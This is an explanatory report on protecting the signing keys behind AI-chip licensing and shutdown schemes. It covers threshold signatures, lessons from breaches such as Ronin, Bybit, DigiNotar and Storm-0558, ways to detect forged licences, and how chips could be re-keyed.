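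An update can also change the list of signers or the number required. If any three of five keys can approve an update, a thief with three could remove every other signer. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more approvals for bigger changes, such as a supermajority to replace the whole system but a smaller majority to adjust a setting within a fixed range. Changes to the list of signers should need the most approvals. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad similarly wants "a quorum to change the quorum".

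The same counting method could work for licences. Petrie suggests that the 2025 off-switch could require approval from several independent bodies. The method works with any signature algorithm and shows which holders signed, and that would help investigators after a theft. But three ECDSA signatures take 192 bytes instead of 64, and three of the small SLH-DSA signatures take about 23,600 bytes. Each security block would also need either roughly three times as long to check the signatures or more circuitry.

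Ansari rates this kind of shared control as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and designers have not settled how to manage the keys or what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

### Signing without assembling the key

With threshold signatures, each holder has a share of one key, and the shares are never combined. The best-known example is FROST, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which are easier to generate jointly from key shares than ECDSA signatures.

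To make an ordinary Schnorr signature, the signer picks a secret random number *u* and calculates a number *c* from the message and some public values. With the private key *d*, the signer then calculates:

*s* = *u* + *c* × *d*

This involves only addition and multiplication by a public number, so each holder can calculate part of *s* from their own share. Suppose *c* is 10, and holders 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier example pick the random numbers 5, 8 and 11. In arithmetic that wraps around at 101, their parts are:

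- holder 1: 5 + 10 × 3 × 42 = 53
- holder 2: 8 − 10 × 3 × 77 = 21
- holder 3: 11 + 10 × 21 = 19

The parts add up to 93 modulo 101. A single signer with the whole key and a random number of 24 (the sum of 5, 8 and 11) would calculate 24 + 10 × 17 = 194, which is also 93 modulo 101. The holders have produced the same signature without revealing their shares.

FROST takes two rounds of messages. The holders first exchange commitments to their random numbers, then send their parts of the signature. Each holder uses two random numbers, which stops a dishonest holder from combining several signing sessions to forge a signature. Reusing them in another signature could expose the holder's share of the key, much as the same mistake exposed Sony's whole key.

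With FROST, the chip needs only one public key and checks an ordinary Schnorr signature. That would suit the tiny security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design, but the main blocks check ECDSA signatures. Threshold versions of ECDSA exist, but they are more complicated because signing requires dividing by a secret number. A designer who wanted to use FROST would do better to build blocks that check Schnorr signatures from the start. A large quantum computer would break both FROST and ECDSA, so separate post-quantum signatures may be a safer choice for long-lived chips.

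If a dealer creates the key and hands out the shares, the whole key still exists in one place at first. The holders can avoid this by generating their shares together. A chip cannot detect which method they used, so a regulator would need trustworthy witnesses to confirm that nobody kept a complete copy.

### Independent break-ins and shared flaws

In the 3-of-5 example, the thief succeeds by compromising three, four or five holders:

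- exactly three: 10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> = 0.113%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 = 0.003%
- all five: 0.05<sup>5</sup> = 0.00003%

The total is about 0.12%, or 43 times lower than the 5% chance for a single holder.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that a thief finds a flaw shared by every holder, such as a bug in the HSM model they all use to protect their shares. The thief's overall chance rises to 1% + 99% × 0.12%, or about 1.1%. The shared flaw accounts for about nine-tenths of that risk, so requiring a fourth signature would reduce the total only to 1.0%. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often thieves compromise holders of governance keys.

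### How many losses would block licences?

In a k-of-n scheme, at least k of the n key holders must sign to issue a licence, so n − k + 1 unavailable or unwilling holders are enough to block licensing. That is three holders in a 3-of-5 scheme but only one in a 5-of-5 scheme.

The table assumes five holders, each with a 5% chance of being compromised by a thief and a 5% chance of losing their key or share.

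| Signatures needed | Chance of theft | Chance of theft with a 1% shared flaw | Losses that block licences | Chance of that many losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 23.4% | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 1 | 22.6% |

Shamir recommends setting n to 2k − 1, as in a 3-of-5 scheme, so that it takes k holders either to steal the key or to block its use. Requiring four signatures instead of three would make blocking about 20 times more likely in this example, but would barely reduce theft if the holders shared a flaw.

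The right threshold also depends on what the key does. Losing a licensing key would do more harm than losing a disablement key, so a regulator might require three of five signatures for licences but four of five for stop commands. According to Ansari, proposals to make several jurisdictions agree before disabling chips exist only as concepts.

As long as k holders still have their shares, they can replace a lost share or create one for a new holder without changing the public key that the chips trust. If each holder signed with a separate key instead, the chips would have to accept the new holder's public key. Losses are most dangerous when they happen together or go unnoticed, so holders should regularly test that their shares still work.

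Holders may also be temporarily unavailable. If each were offline 5% of the time, a 3-of-5 scheme could not sign for about 10 hours a year, and a 4-of-5 scheme for about eight days. Owners with eight-day licences might not notice a short outage, but a chip with the 2025 design could not restart until enough holders returned. Davidad wants flexHEG's rules to be updatable perhaps every 10 minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency. That would require k holders to be online almost all the time, which would make them easier for intruders to reach.

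### Ronin and Harmony

The games company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. A "bridge" let users move cryptocurrency between Ronin and another blockchain, Ethereum. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators.

In March 2022, thieves took 173,600 units of the currency ether and 25.5 million units of USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar. Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $620 million. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains how they got the signatures:

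1. They compromised one Sky Mavis employee through a targeted phishing attack.
2. They used that access to get into the company's systems and take control of its four validators.
3. They found an old permission that let Sky Mavis get signatures from a fifth validator, run by Axie DAO, a separate organisation. Axie DAO had granted it in November 2021 to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended a month later, but nobody revoked the permission.

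Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says five private keys were hacked. But it also says the thieves got the fifth signature, Axie DAO's, through a Sky Mavis server, so they may never have copied Axie DAO's key.

The scheme seemed to require five break-ins but required only one. If the nine validators were independent and a thief had a 5% chance of compromising each, the chance of getting five would be about 0.003%. If one break-in compromised all four Sky Mavis validators and the other five were independent, the chance would be 1.1%. With the old permission still in place, that one break-in would be enough, so the chance would be about 5%, the same as for a single key.

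Ronin blamed its small number of validators for the theft, and planned to increase it to 21 within months and eventually to more than 100. Adding validators would help only if different organisations ran them. Shamir's scheme lets a designer give an important person several shares, but a thief who compromises that person gets them all.

Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators failed to keep up with the blockchain. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight of nine, so two unavailable validators could stop withdrawals. If each validator were independently unavailable 5% of the time, withdrawals would stop about 7% of the time, up from 0.003% under the old threshold.

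Thieves took about $100 million from another bridge, Harmony's Horizon, in June 2022. Horizon needed only two of five signatures, according to the security company Halborn. Even if each key had an independent holder, a thief with a 5% chance of compromising each one would have a 2.3% chance of getting at least two.

But Harmony stored the keys itself, so the holders were not independent. According to a company statement quoted by Security Affairs, Harmony had encrypted the keys twice and never kept more than one unencrypted key on the same machine. The attackers still decrypted several. Spreading keys across machines offers limited protection if one company's systems can decrypt them all.

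### Bybit's deceived signers

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without needing to steal its keys. They took it from a "cold wallet", whose keys Bybit kept offline. At least three people had to approve each transfer, according to NCC Group, a security company.

Bybit's signers used a website run by another company, Safe, to prepare and approve transfers. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that the attackers got into a Safe developer's computer and planted a script aimed at Bybit. When the signers went to approve a routine transfer, the website showed them the expected transaction and destination, but they were signing a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

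The signers had hardware devices that protected their keys, but they approved the transaction without checking its full details on those devices, according to Communications of the ACM. Bybit said outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. Bybit had an interest in saying so, but Safe confirmed that the attackers had compromised Safe's systems.

A higher threshold would probably not have stopped the theft, because every extra signer would have seen the same false information. FROST would not have helped either, because it protects the key but does not ensure that signers understand the message they are signing. The FBI attributed both this theft and the Ronin theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

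### Refreshing the shares

A thief can also collect shares over many years. If a thief has a 5% chance each year of copying any one holder's share, and the holders never change their shares, the thief has about a 32% chance of having at least three of the five after ten years.

Shamir's remedy is to pick a new random polynomial with the same private key at *x* = 0. In the earlier example, the holders could replace the random numbers 20 and 5 with 33 and 8. The first three shares would change from 42, 77 and 21 to 58, 14 and 87, which still give a key of 17. But a thief who combined the old shares of holders 1 and 2 with the new share of holder 3 would calculate 83 instead of 17.

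If the holders refreshed their shares every year, the thief's chance over ten years would fall to about 1.2%. This assumes that they also remove any intruders each time, since an intruder still in a holder's system could copy the new share. The holders must also destroy their old shares, including backups, because any three from the same year would still reveal the key.

The holders can refresh their shares without assembling the key. Each one creates a random polynomial that equals zero at *x* = 0 and gives each holder the polynomial's value at that holder's point. Each holder then adds the values it receives to its old share. The public key stays the same, so the chips need no update. This is a major advantage for the 2025 design, whose public key is fixed in the circuit. Refreshing cannot help once a thief has k shares from the same year, because the thief can then compute the private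 key.

### Using different equipment

Suppose each model of HSM has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. If all five holders in a 3-of-5 scheme use the same model, a thief's overall chance of success is 1.1%, as before. If two use one model, two use another and one uses a third, the chance falls to about 0.44%. With five different models, it falls to about 0.19%. A published standard such as FROST makes it easier to mix models, because different manufacturers can build devices that work together.

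The same principle applies to software, cloud providers, buildings and administrators. A regulator could check that a thief who compromised any one of them would reach fewer than k shares. Each should also be able to cause the loss of at most n − k shares, so that a single fire or software fault can't block licences. In a 3-of-5 scheme, for example, no supplier or administrator should be able to expose or destroy more than two shares.

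Designers could also use diverse equipment inside the chip's security system. Petrie and Aarne suggest having flexHEG processors from different manufacturers run the same instructions and compare their results. With three processors, two could outvote a faulty one. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which two rival blocs each supply a processor, and the device locks if the results differ. They suggest this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. But either bloc's processor could stop the chip, because a single failure blocks a 2-of-2 scheme.

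### Checking what is being signed

To avoid being deceived as Bybit's signers were, each holder needs an independent way to see what they are signing. Before signing, a holder's system should read the licence itself, not just a hash supplied by another computer, and compare it with the holder's own records. The checking software should come from a different developer than the software that prepares the requests.

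Each holder would leave routine licences to this system, but people should confirm changes to the list of authorised chips. Each holder should do so separately, for example by contacting the data centre's inspectors. If all five copied the list from one central register, an intruder could fool them all with one false entry.

Suppose a check has a 10% chance of missing a false request. If every holder relies on the same check, the request has a 10% chance of getting through. If five holders check it independently and three must approve it, the chance falls to about 0.86%. But an intruder who could submit 100 different false requests would still have about a 58% chance of getting at least one approved. A holder who rejects a suspicious request should therefore warn the others, so they can stop signing for that applicant until someone investigates.

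## How would anyone notice that a key had been compromised?

A forged shutdown would be obvious within minutes. When attackers disabled Viasat's modems, customers lost their connections and knew at once that something was wrong. Forged licences could go unnoticed for years, because the chips keep running and their owners want to keep the forgery secret.

After a shutdown, investigators would still have to find the cause, because faulty firmware could also stop thousands of chips. If they recovered a stop command with a valid signature, and the regulator had no record of sending it, they would know that somebody else could sign with the disablement key. If licences were forged, investigators may have no file to examine, because smuggled chips do not report to anyone.

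### Checking the HSM's records

A regulator could check whether its HSM had signed anything it should not have:

1. The HSM numbers each signature and records a hash of the licence it signed.
2. A separate machine, run by different staff, copies each record immediately.
3. Auditors compare the copies with the licences that the regulator meant to issue.
4. They investigate any signature that does not match an approved application.

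If an intruder used the HSM to license 10,000 diverted chips, the comparison would reveal 10,000 extra signatures. Storage would be manageable, since even the 2025 design's two billion signatures a day would produce only about 64 gigabytes of hashes daily.

An intruder who first added the chips to the approved list would pass this check, because every signature would match an application. Auditors would also need evidence from outside the signing system, such as an inspector's report that the chips exist and belong to the applicant.

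If a thief copied the key and signed licences on another computer, the HSM would have no record of those signatures. Its records might show the theft itself if the HSM also logged every backup.

### Matching licences to reported use

The usage reports that Petrie suggests to prevent stockpiling could also expose forgeries. Suppose the regulator has issued a chip ten licences of 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles each. If the chip reports 13 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles of use, at least three licences' worth came from a source other than the regulator. A chip under the 2024 design might also reveal a forgery by rejecting a genuine licence. For example, a chip that had already accepted forged licences up to number 60 would refuse the regulator's licence 58.

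Matching only works on chips that still report. The 10,000 diverted chips would stop reporting once the regulator cut them off, whether they had halted or were running on forged licences. Matching would mainly catch an approved data centre that bought forged licences to exceed its allowance.

The 2025 design would need extra circuitry for these reports, since its main security blocks have no key with which to sign them.

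### DigiNotar's forged certificates

A comparison of this kind exposed an attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, the signed files with which websites prove their identity to browsers. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in HSMs in a secure room. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the report of the security company that investigated, gives the main dates:

- **17 June 2011:** an intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers.
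- **10 July:** the intruder made DigiNotar's own system issue the first forged certificate.
- **19 July:** staff repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with the company's records. It found a mismatch, and they revoked the forgeries they could identify.
- **20 July:** the intruder created another 124.
- **28 August:** a Gmail user in Iran posted a browser warning about a forged Google certificate that DigiNotar had missed.

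The intruder was therefore in the network for about a month before anybody noticed, and issued certificates for nine days. A working test might have caught the first forgeries sooner, but might still have missed the Google certificate. Fox-IT found that certificate's serial number only in a deleted file, and the intruder had deleted or altered other records on the servers.

Attackers used the Google certificate for weeks to intercept people's connections to Google. Fox-IT counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The Gmail user saw a warning because Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. That check did not require DigiNotar's records to be complete.

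### The Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft

In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge tokens, which are signed messages that give a user access to an account. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group had accessed email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Google's researchers linked it to the group behind the 2011 RSA breach.

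Microsoft learned of the theft only after a customer, the US State Department, noticed unusual access to its mail system on 15 June 2023. The next day, a rule that department staff had written to monitor a log of mailbox access raised several alerts. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft. They could see the log only because the department paid for a premium service. British victims did not have that service, which made it harder for Britain's cyber agency to check when the intrusion had begun.

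Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. It did not realise until 26 June that somebody was signing tokens with one of its own keys. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021.

The known intrusions began in mid-May and went unnoticed for about a month. There may have been earlier ones, because the relevant logs went back only 30 days. The key could have been stolen much earlier. Microsoft investigated 46 theories, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. In September 2023, it announced that the group had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) now states, in a correction added in March 2024, that the company has not found a crash dump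 containing the key. Microsoft also had no logs showing the theft. When the board finished its review that month, the company still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

The board recommends that cloud companies record every token they issue and reject any that are not in their records, as Google already did for many of its own tokens. A forged token would then fail even if its signature was valid. This rule is harder to apply to a smuggled AI chip because the smuggler can prevent the chip from contacting the regulator.

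### Requiring proof from a public log

A public log could let a chip check the regulator's records without an internet connection. Neither of Petrie's designs includes one, but the web uses similar logs for certificates, under the name Certificate Transparency. For AI chips, the log could work as follows:

1. The regulator sends each signed licence to the log, which a separate organisation runs.
2. The log's operator calculates a hash of each licence, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left. This is called the root.
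3. The operator signs the root and publishes it.
4. The regulator sends the chip its licence with the signed root and a "proof of inclusion", which contains the other hashes needed to get from that licence to the root.
5. The chip repeats the calculation. If it gets the same root and the operator's signature is valid, the licence is in the log.

The proof is short because each step halves the number of hashes left. In a log of eight licences, a proof needs three hashes. A million chips under the 2024 design would need about 47 million licences a year, and a proof in a log of that size needs only 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

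Anyone who has saved an old root can also ask for proof that the log still contains every earlier entry. The operator therefore cannot delete a licence without being detected, which is why engineers call such a log "append-only".

If chips refused licences without this proof, a thief would have to put every forged licence in the log before using it. The regulator could compare the log with its own records each day and would soon find any licence it had not issued, even if the chip was in a secret data centre. The log would reveal the theft but would not stop the first forged licences from working, unless its operator also refused entries that the regulator had not confirmed.

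If chips did not require proof that a licence had been logged, a thief would leave the forged licences out of the log, and an auditor would find only genuine ones there. The log could still help outsiders notice if the regulator itself licensed somebody it should not have.

The log's signing key would be another target. A thief with both keys could create a false log, sign its root and show it only to the diverted chips. The chips could guard against this by requiring several independent organisations to sign each root, as in a threshold scheme.

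The log would also need to protect owners' privacy, since a public list of device IDs and renewal dates would help spies. It could publish only hashes of the licences, as long as each licence contained enough random data to stop outsiders from guessing its contents. The regulator would still recognise the hashes of its own licences and notice any others.

Under the 2024 design, the chipmaker could add the check with a firmware update, but a thief with the firmware-signing key could remove it. The check would be harder to fit into the 2025 design's tiny security blocks. If every block's licence had its own log entry, each proof from a year's log would contain 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for the licence's ECDSA signature.

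### Searching for chips that should have stopped

Without such a log, the best evidence of a stolen licensing key might be a chip that keeps running after it should have stopped. The US Commerce Department already looks for diverted chips using trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and overseas checks, as Jacob Feldgoise of CSET explains to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

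Location checks could produce more leads. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one, location checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. But a location check can only show that a chip is not where it should be or has stopped responding. Investigators would need to examine the chip to find out whether somebody has stolen the licensing key.

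Under the 2024 design, they could read its licence memory:

- A valid licence that the regulator never issued would show that somebody else could sign with the key.
- A licence that the regulator did issue would point to a stolen licence file or a false application.
- If the chip had no valid licence, somebody had probably broken the lock or altered the firmware.

Investigators could also pose as customers and buy a licence for a chip of their own. A single licence with a valid signature but no matching record would show that the key was no longer safe. Under the 2025 design, they would have to test the licence on a running chip, because each licence must match a fresh nonce from the chip.

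A dealer in forged licences would be much easier to catch than a state that kept the key for itself. Suppose each user of forged licences has a 5% chance of being discovered each year. A single secret data centre would have about a 50% chance of staying hidden for 13 years. If a dealer had 50 customers, there would be a 92% chance that at least one was discovered within a year.

### Why it is hard to prove that no licence was issued

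A single forged licence can prove that a key is compromised, but clean records don't prove that it is safe, because someone may have altered them or the evidence may have been erased. DigiNotar, for example, kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled. Its HSMs erased their logs whenever they were switched off, and those logs were already gone when Fox-IT arrived.

The intruder could also have copied the serial number and dates of a genuine certificate into a forged one. A match with DigiNotar's records therefore no longer showed that a certificate was genuine. Fox-IT identified 531 forgeries and could not rule out others.

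The intruder had controlled all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificates. Fox-IT could rule out forgery on only one, which handled certificates for shop payments. That server's key had to be activated with a smartcard, which had reportedly been in a vault throughout the attack. The card's location was better evidence than any of the logs, but DigiNotar had no records of when staff had used its other smartcards.

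A regulator that kept its licensing key offline could offer similar evidence. Intact tamper-evident bags at each ceremony would suggest that nobody had used the HSM since the previous ceremony. They would not show that nobody had copied the key when staff first generated it, or calculated it from the regulator's signatures by exploiting a flaw in them.

Good records would at least help investigators trace a theft once they had found a forged licence. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping logs of access to a key while the key is in use and for at least two years afterwards, and perhaps ten years for the most valuable logs. Keeping logs for only thirty days would be far too short for licensing, because a forged licence might not surface until years after the theft.

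### False reports from extracted device keys

A smuggler who used an extracted device key to fake a chip's location could also fake its reports of licence use, so that the regulator's records matched. The regulator would continue to issue genuine licences, and the smuggler could load them into the real chip somewhere else. The smuggler would have to extract a separate device key from every chip, but would not need the licensing key.

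Researchers have extracted comparable keys from server processors. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers with physical access have obtained the keys that some Intel processors use to sign attestations, and that recent such attacks have cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against these physical attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that an attacker could forge reports from one generation of AMD server processors to make their firmware appear up to date. Neither paper reports extracting a device key from an AI chip, so this is indirect evidence about chips like the H100.

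Standard checks would not detect a report signed with an extracted key. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the verifier for Nvidia's GPUs checks a chain of five certificates, uses Nvidia's online service to check whether any has been revoked, and compares the driver and firmware with Nvidia's reference records. A false report could pass all of these checks until somebody told Nvidia which chip's certificate to revoke.

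Rezabek and colleagues propose tying each attestation to a second one, from a security chip that the data centre's owner has certified. They built a working version on Google's cloud. The scheme assumes that the owner is honest, which is a reasonable assumption for a large cloud company with a reputation to protect, but it would be little use against a front company that ran its own data centre.

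Another option is to recognise a chip by small physical differences instead of a stored key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A national scheme would need extremely low error rates. If a regulator checked a million chips every week and wrongly rejected 0.1% of them, it would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms a week.

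Petrie and colleagues explain that FlexHEG's sealed case would erase the chip's private key if somebody tried to open it, making the key harder to extract. Petrie and Aarne think a case that only shows signs of tampering would be enough for some purposes, because nobody could tamper with large numbers of chips unnoticed.

Noticing a compromised key would depend on inspections, but the regulator might not need many. Suppose 10,000 of a million registered chips are missing and computers are sending false reports in their place. If inspectors asked to see 300 chips chosen at random from the register, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was missing. The visits would have to be unannounced, or the owner might borrow chips to show the inspectors.

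### Acting on uncertain evidence

A regulator will probably have to respond before it knows whether a theft has happened. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody has stolen its licensing key. Suppose also that its monitoring system would raise an alarm 90% of the time if the key had been stolen, and 5% of the time if it had not. After one alarm, the chance of a theft would be about 15%. After a second, independent alarm, it would be about 77%.

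Whether 15% is enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose replacing the key would stop a million chips for a day. If each chip costs $25,000 and is used for four years, the lost day would cost about $17 million. The regulator would eventually have to replace a stolen key anyway, so that money would be wasted only if the alarm was false. If waiting for proof of a real theft would allow another $100 million of harm, the regulator should replace the key once the chance of theft exceeded about 15%.

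The harm from forged licences is hard to estimate, so the exact level of confidence at which the regulator should replace a key is a guess. But if its chips can accept a new key cheaply, the regulator should clearly not wait until it is certain that the old one was compromised. If the chips could not accept a new key, the regulator would have to replace them, at a cost of $25 billion for a million chips, and it might knowingly leave a stolen key in use instead.

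Some responses are cheap enough to justify after a single alarm. The regulator could:

- copy its logs to a machine that nobody who works on the signing system can alter
- retire the current issuing key, if licences come from one, and start using another
- send inspectors to look at a random sample of chips
- try to buy a forged licence

The DigiNotar case shows the danger of ending a response too early. By the end of July 2011, the company's staff believed they had contained the attack, but the Google certificate appeared about a month later. On 1 September, DigiNotar began treating every certificate missing from its records as revoked, which it could have done in July. The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in the company two days later. But many public services relied on DigiNotar, so the government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, when the company was already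 bankrupt.

Acting quickly has a drawback even when the theft is real, because it alerts the thief. During the Storm-0558 attack, British investigators had to weigh shutting down the affected systems against leaving them running to learn more. A regulator might likewise watch a suspected dealer for a few days to identify the dealer's customers. It should not wait if the stolen key can disable chips, because the thief could use it at any moment.

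The regulator also needs to find out how the thief got in, or it might lose the new key in the same way. Microsoft could not find out, so it issued new keys from a system it considered safer. Its engineers had some evidence that cancelling the old key worked, because Storm-0558 almost immediately began sending phishing emails to try to get back into the same accounts. A regulator would get no such signal from smuggled chips that never accepted the new key.

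Officials should count chips with expired licences as possibly still running even if they only weakly suspect that a key has been compromised. This would do little harm if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

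## Can chips already in use be given new keys?

A regulator can re-key chips already in use if the chips can accept a new public key and their holders install it. Lawful owners usually would, because they need genuine licences and want protection from forged stop commands. Anyone running diverted chips on forged licences would refuse, since the new key would make the forgeries useless. Re-keying is therefore a good remedy when a disablement key is stolen, but it works poorly for a stolen licensing key unless old keys expire by themselves.

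### Where a chip keeps the public key

Re-keying changes the public key with which a chip checks signatures. How hard that is depends on where the chip keeps it.

In Petrie's 2025 design, the key is part of the silicon, so nobody can correct it later. Petrie prefers this to writing the key into each chip after manufacture, because somebody could then write the wrong one by accident or on purpose.

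The 2024 design keeps the regulator's public key in firmware, so the chipmaker can replace it with an update.

A chip can also store a hash of the key in one-time fuses, as Intel Boot Guard does. A typical hash is 256 bits long, and each bit needs a fuse. Some AI chips may not have enough spare fuses for even one new hash.

Storing spare keys in advance uses fewer fuses. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* describes this method for devices without a network connection. The manufacturer stores several public keys on the device, along with a table of those it should no longer accept. Retiring a key could take a single fuse, but once the spares run out, the device cannot get any more. Post-quantum keys are also large, and five public keys for the largest version of ML-DSA would take about 13 kilobytes. Storing a 32-byte hash of each key instead would take only 160 bytes,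 but every signed message would then have to include the full public key.

Spare keys can increase the risk of theft. Suppose each of five private keys has an independent 1% chance of being stolen each year. If a chip accepts all five, the chance that a thief gets a usable key is 4.9% a year. The chip should therefore accept only one key at a time, and the command to switch to the next should need a signature from a separate key, such as an offline root key. If the spare key's own signature were enough, a thief who stole it could activate it immediately and retire the regulator's current key.

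Adding spare keys to the 2025 design would help if a key were destroyed, but not if one were stolen. The main security blocks have no permanent memory, so they would lose any record that a key had been retired when the power went off. Storing a shared record elsewhere on the chip would not be safe, because Petrie assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the block. One variant gives each block permanent memory made of antifuses, which a high voltage permanently connects. But the voltage comes from outside the block, and Petrie notes that an attacker might be able to disable it. The holder of a diverted chip could then stop the block from recording that a key had been retired.

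| Where the public key is | Can the regulator replace it? | How a holder could keep the old key |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in silicon | No | No action needed |
| Firmware | Yes, with the chipmaker's help | Refuse the update |
| One-time fuses | Only if enough fuses are left | Refuse the update, or block the voltage that writes to the fuses |
| Spare slots | Until the spares run out | Refuse the order to change slots, or block the voltage |

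Designers could also put the key in a part that data centres can replace. Petrie and Aarne consider running flexHEG's checks on a plug-in server management card, which technicians can swap without changing the motherboard. Replacing a card would be much cheaper than replacing a $25,000 chip. But they warn that an attacker may be able to separate added hardware from the chip more easily than built-in hardware.

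### Re-keying a chip, step by step

Suppose somebody has stolen the licensing key for chips that use the 2024 design. The regulator could re-key a chip as follows:

1. **Authenticate the new key.** The regulator generates a new key and gives the public half to the chipmaker in person. The chipmaker puts it in new firmware and signs the firmware.
2. **Install it.** The chip checks the chipmaker's signature and loads the firmware, which accepts both the old and the new key for a short time. The regulator sends a licence signed with the new key to test that it works.
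3. **Revoke the old key.** Another update removes the old public key.
4. **Block rollback.** The chip raises its rollback counter, so that the owner cannot reload firmware that trusts the old key.
5. **Confirm the change.** The regulator sends the chip a nonce. The chip returns an attestation containing the nonce, a hash of the public key it now trusts and the value of its counter.

A chip must not use the old key to authenticate the new one. If it did, the thief could install a key of their own and lock the regulator out. The chip can instead use the chipmaker's firmware-signing key to authenticate the new key, as long as the thief does not have that too.

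Testing the new key before removing the old one protects owners from a faulty update. But the chip will accept forged licences until the old key is removed, so after a theft this overlap should last hours, not months. Updated chips will also reject genuine licences signed with the old key, so the regulator will have to replace any that owners have stored.

The last step may require the chipmaker to add the counter to the chip's attestations, because existing ones might not include it, as Petrie points out. Without the counter, an owner could install the new firmware, send a truthful attestation and then go back to the old version.

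### Who would refuse a new key?

If the stolen key were a disablement key, the owners at risk would be the ones who had to install the update. Each chip would be safe as soon as it rejected the old key. Owners who could not update immediately could block incoming commands until they did.

A stolen licensing key is different because the chips that matter most are the diverted ones. Petrie suggests several ways to get owners to install licensing firmware, such as requiring it by law, making it a condition of the warranty, or withdrawing favourable treatment when they apply to buy more chips. The last two give smugglers no reason to install it, because they have no warranty to lose and do not apply for export approval.

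Re-keying lawful chips would still limit how many chips the stolen key could unlock. Chips diverted after the update would reject the old key, so forged licences would work only on chips diverted earlier. If smugglers took 280,000 licensed chips a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, each month of delay in re-keying would add about 23,000 chips that the stolen key could unlock.

The film industry tried to get around this problem by tying revocation to something its customers wanted. AACS is the encryption system on Blu-ray discs and the defunct HD DVD format. Its licensing body can revoke a player's keys by encrypting new discs so that those keys can't unlock them. In early 2007, hackers extracted keys from PC playback software. The licensing body announced in April that it had revoked the affected keys, and honest customers had to update their software to watch new films.

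The revocation did little to stop copying. By the time the new discs went on sale in late May, hackers had already extracted another key. The old key also still unlocked discs already sold. Diverted chips resemble those older discs, because the regulator cannot change which keys they accept.

HDCP, which encrypts video between a player and a screen, shows what can happen when a system's master key leaks. Each HDCP device has a public ID of 20 ones and 20 zeros, and a set of 40 secret numbers. The licensing body calculates the secret numbers from the ID and the master key, a 40-by-40 grid of numbers. If someone extracts one device's secret numbers, the licensing body can add that device's ID to a blocklist, which players receive from new discs.

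In September 2010, somebody published the HDCP master key online. Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed within days that the key was genuine. Anyone could then calculate the secret numbers for any valid ID. There are about 138 billion valid IDs, so a forger could switch to another whenever the licensing body blocked one. Blocking them all would have disabled every genuine device, and a new master key would not have worked with equipment already in people's homes. Version 2 of HDCP uses a different system of keys, but it protects only equipment that supports it.

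A licensing key fixed in silicon would leave a regulator in much the same position. The regulator could block individual forged licences or device IDs on chips it could reach, but a thief could always make more licences, and the chips could not accept a replacement key.

### Changing the internet's root key

Some machines miss a key change even when nobody objects to it. In October 2018, ICANN replaced the DNSSEC root key for the first time. The key's public half was stored on resolvers, the servers that look up internet addresses for users. Planners had feared that as many as 13% of internet users could lose access to websites.

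Müller, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root*, followed the change from start to finish:

- **11 July 2017:** ICANN published the new key, with a signature from the old one. Most resolver software starts to trust a new key automatically after seeing it for 30 days.
- **27 September 2017:** about 8% of the resolvers that reported their keys still had only the old one. ICANN postponed the change, which it had planned for October.
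- **11 October 2018:** ICANN began signing with the new key.
- **11 January 2019:** it revoked the old key.
- **22 March 2019:** it removed the old key from the root zone.

The 30-day wait protects against theft. A thief with the old key could sign a false replacement, but resolvers would not accept it immediately, so ICANN would have time to notice. An AI chip could use a similar delay, but the delay would also apply to the regulator's own replacement key after a theft. That is another reason to use a separate key to authorise changes.

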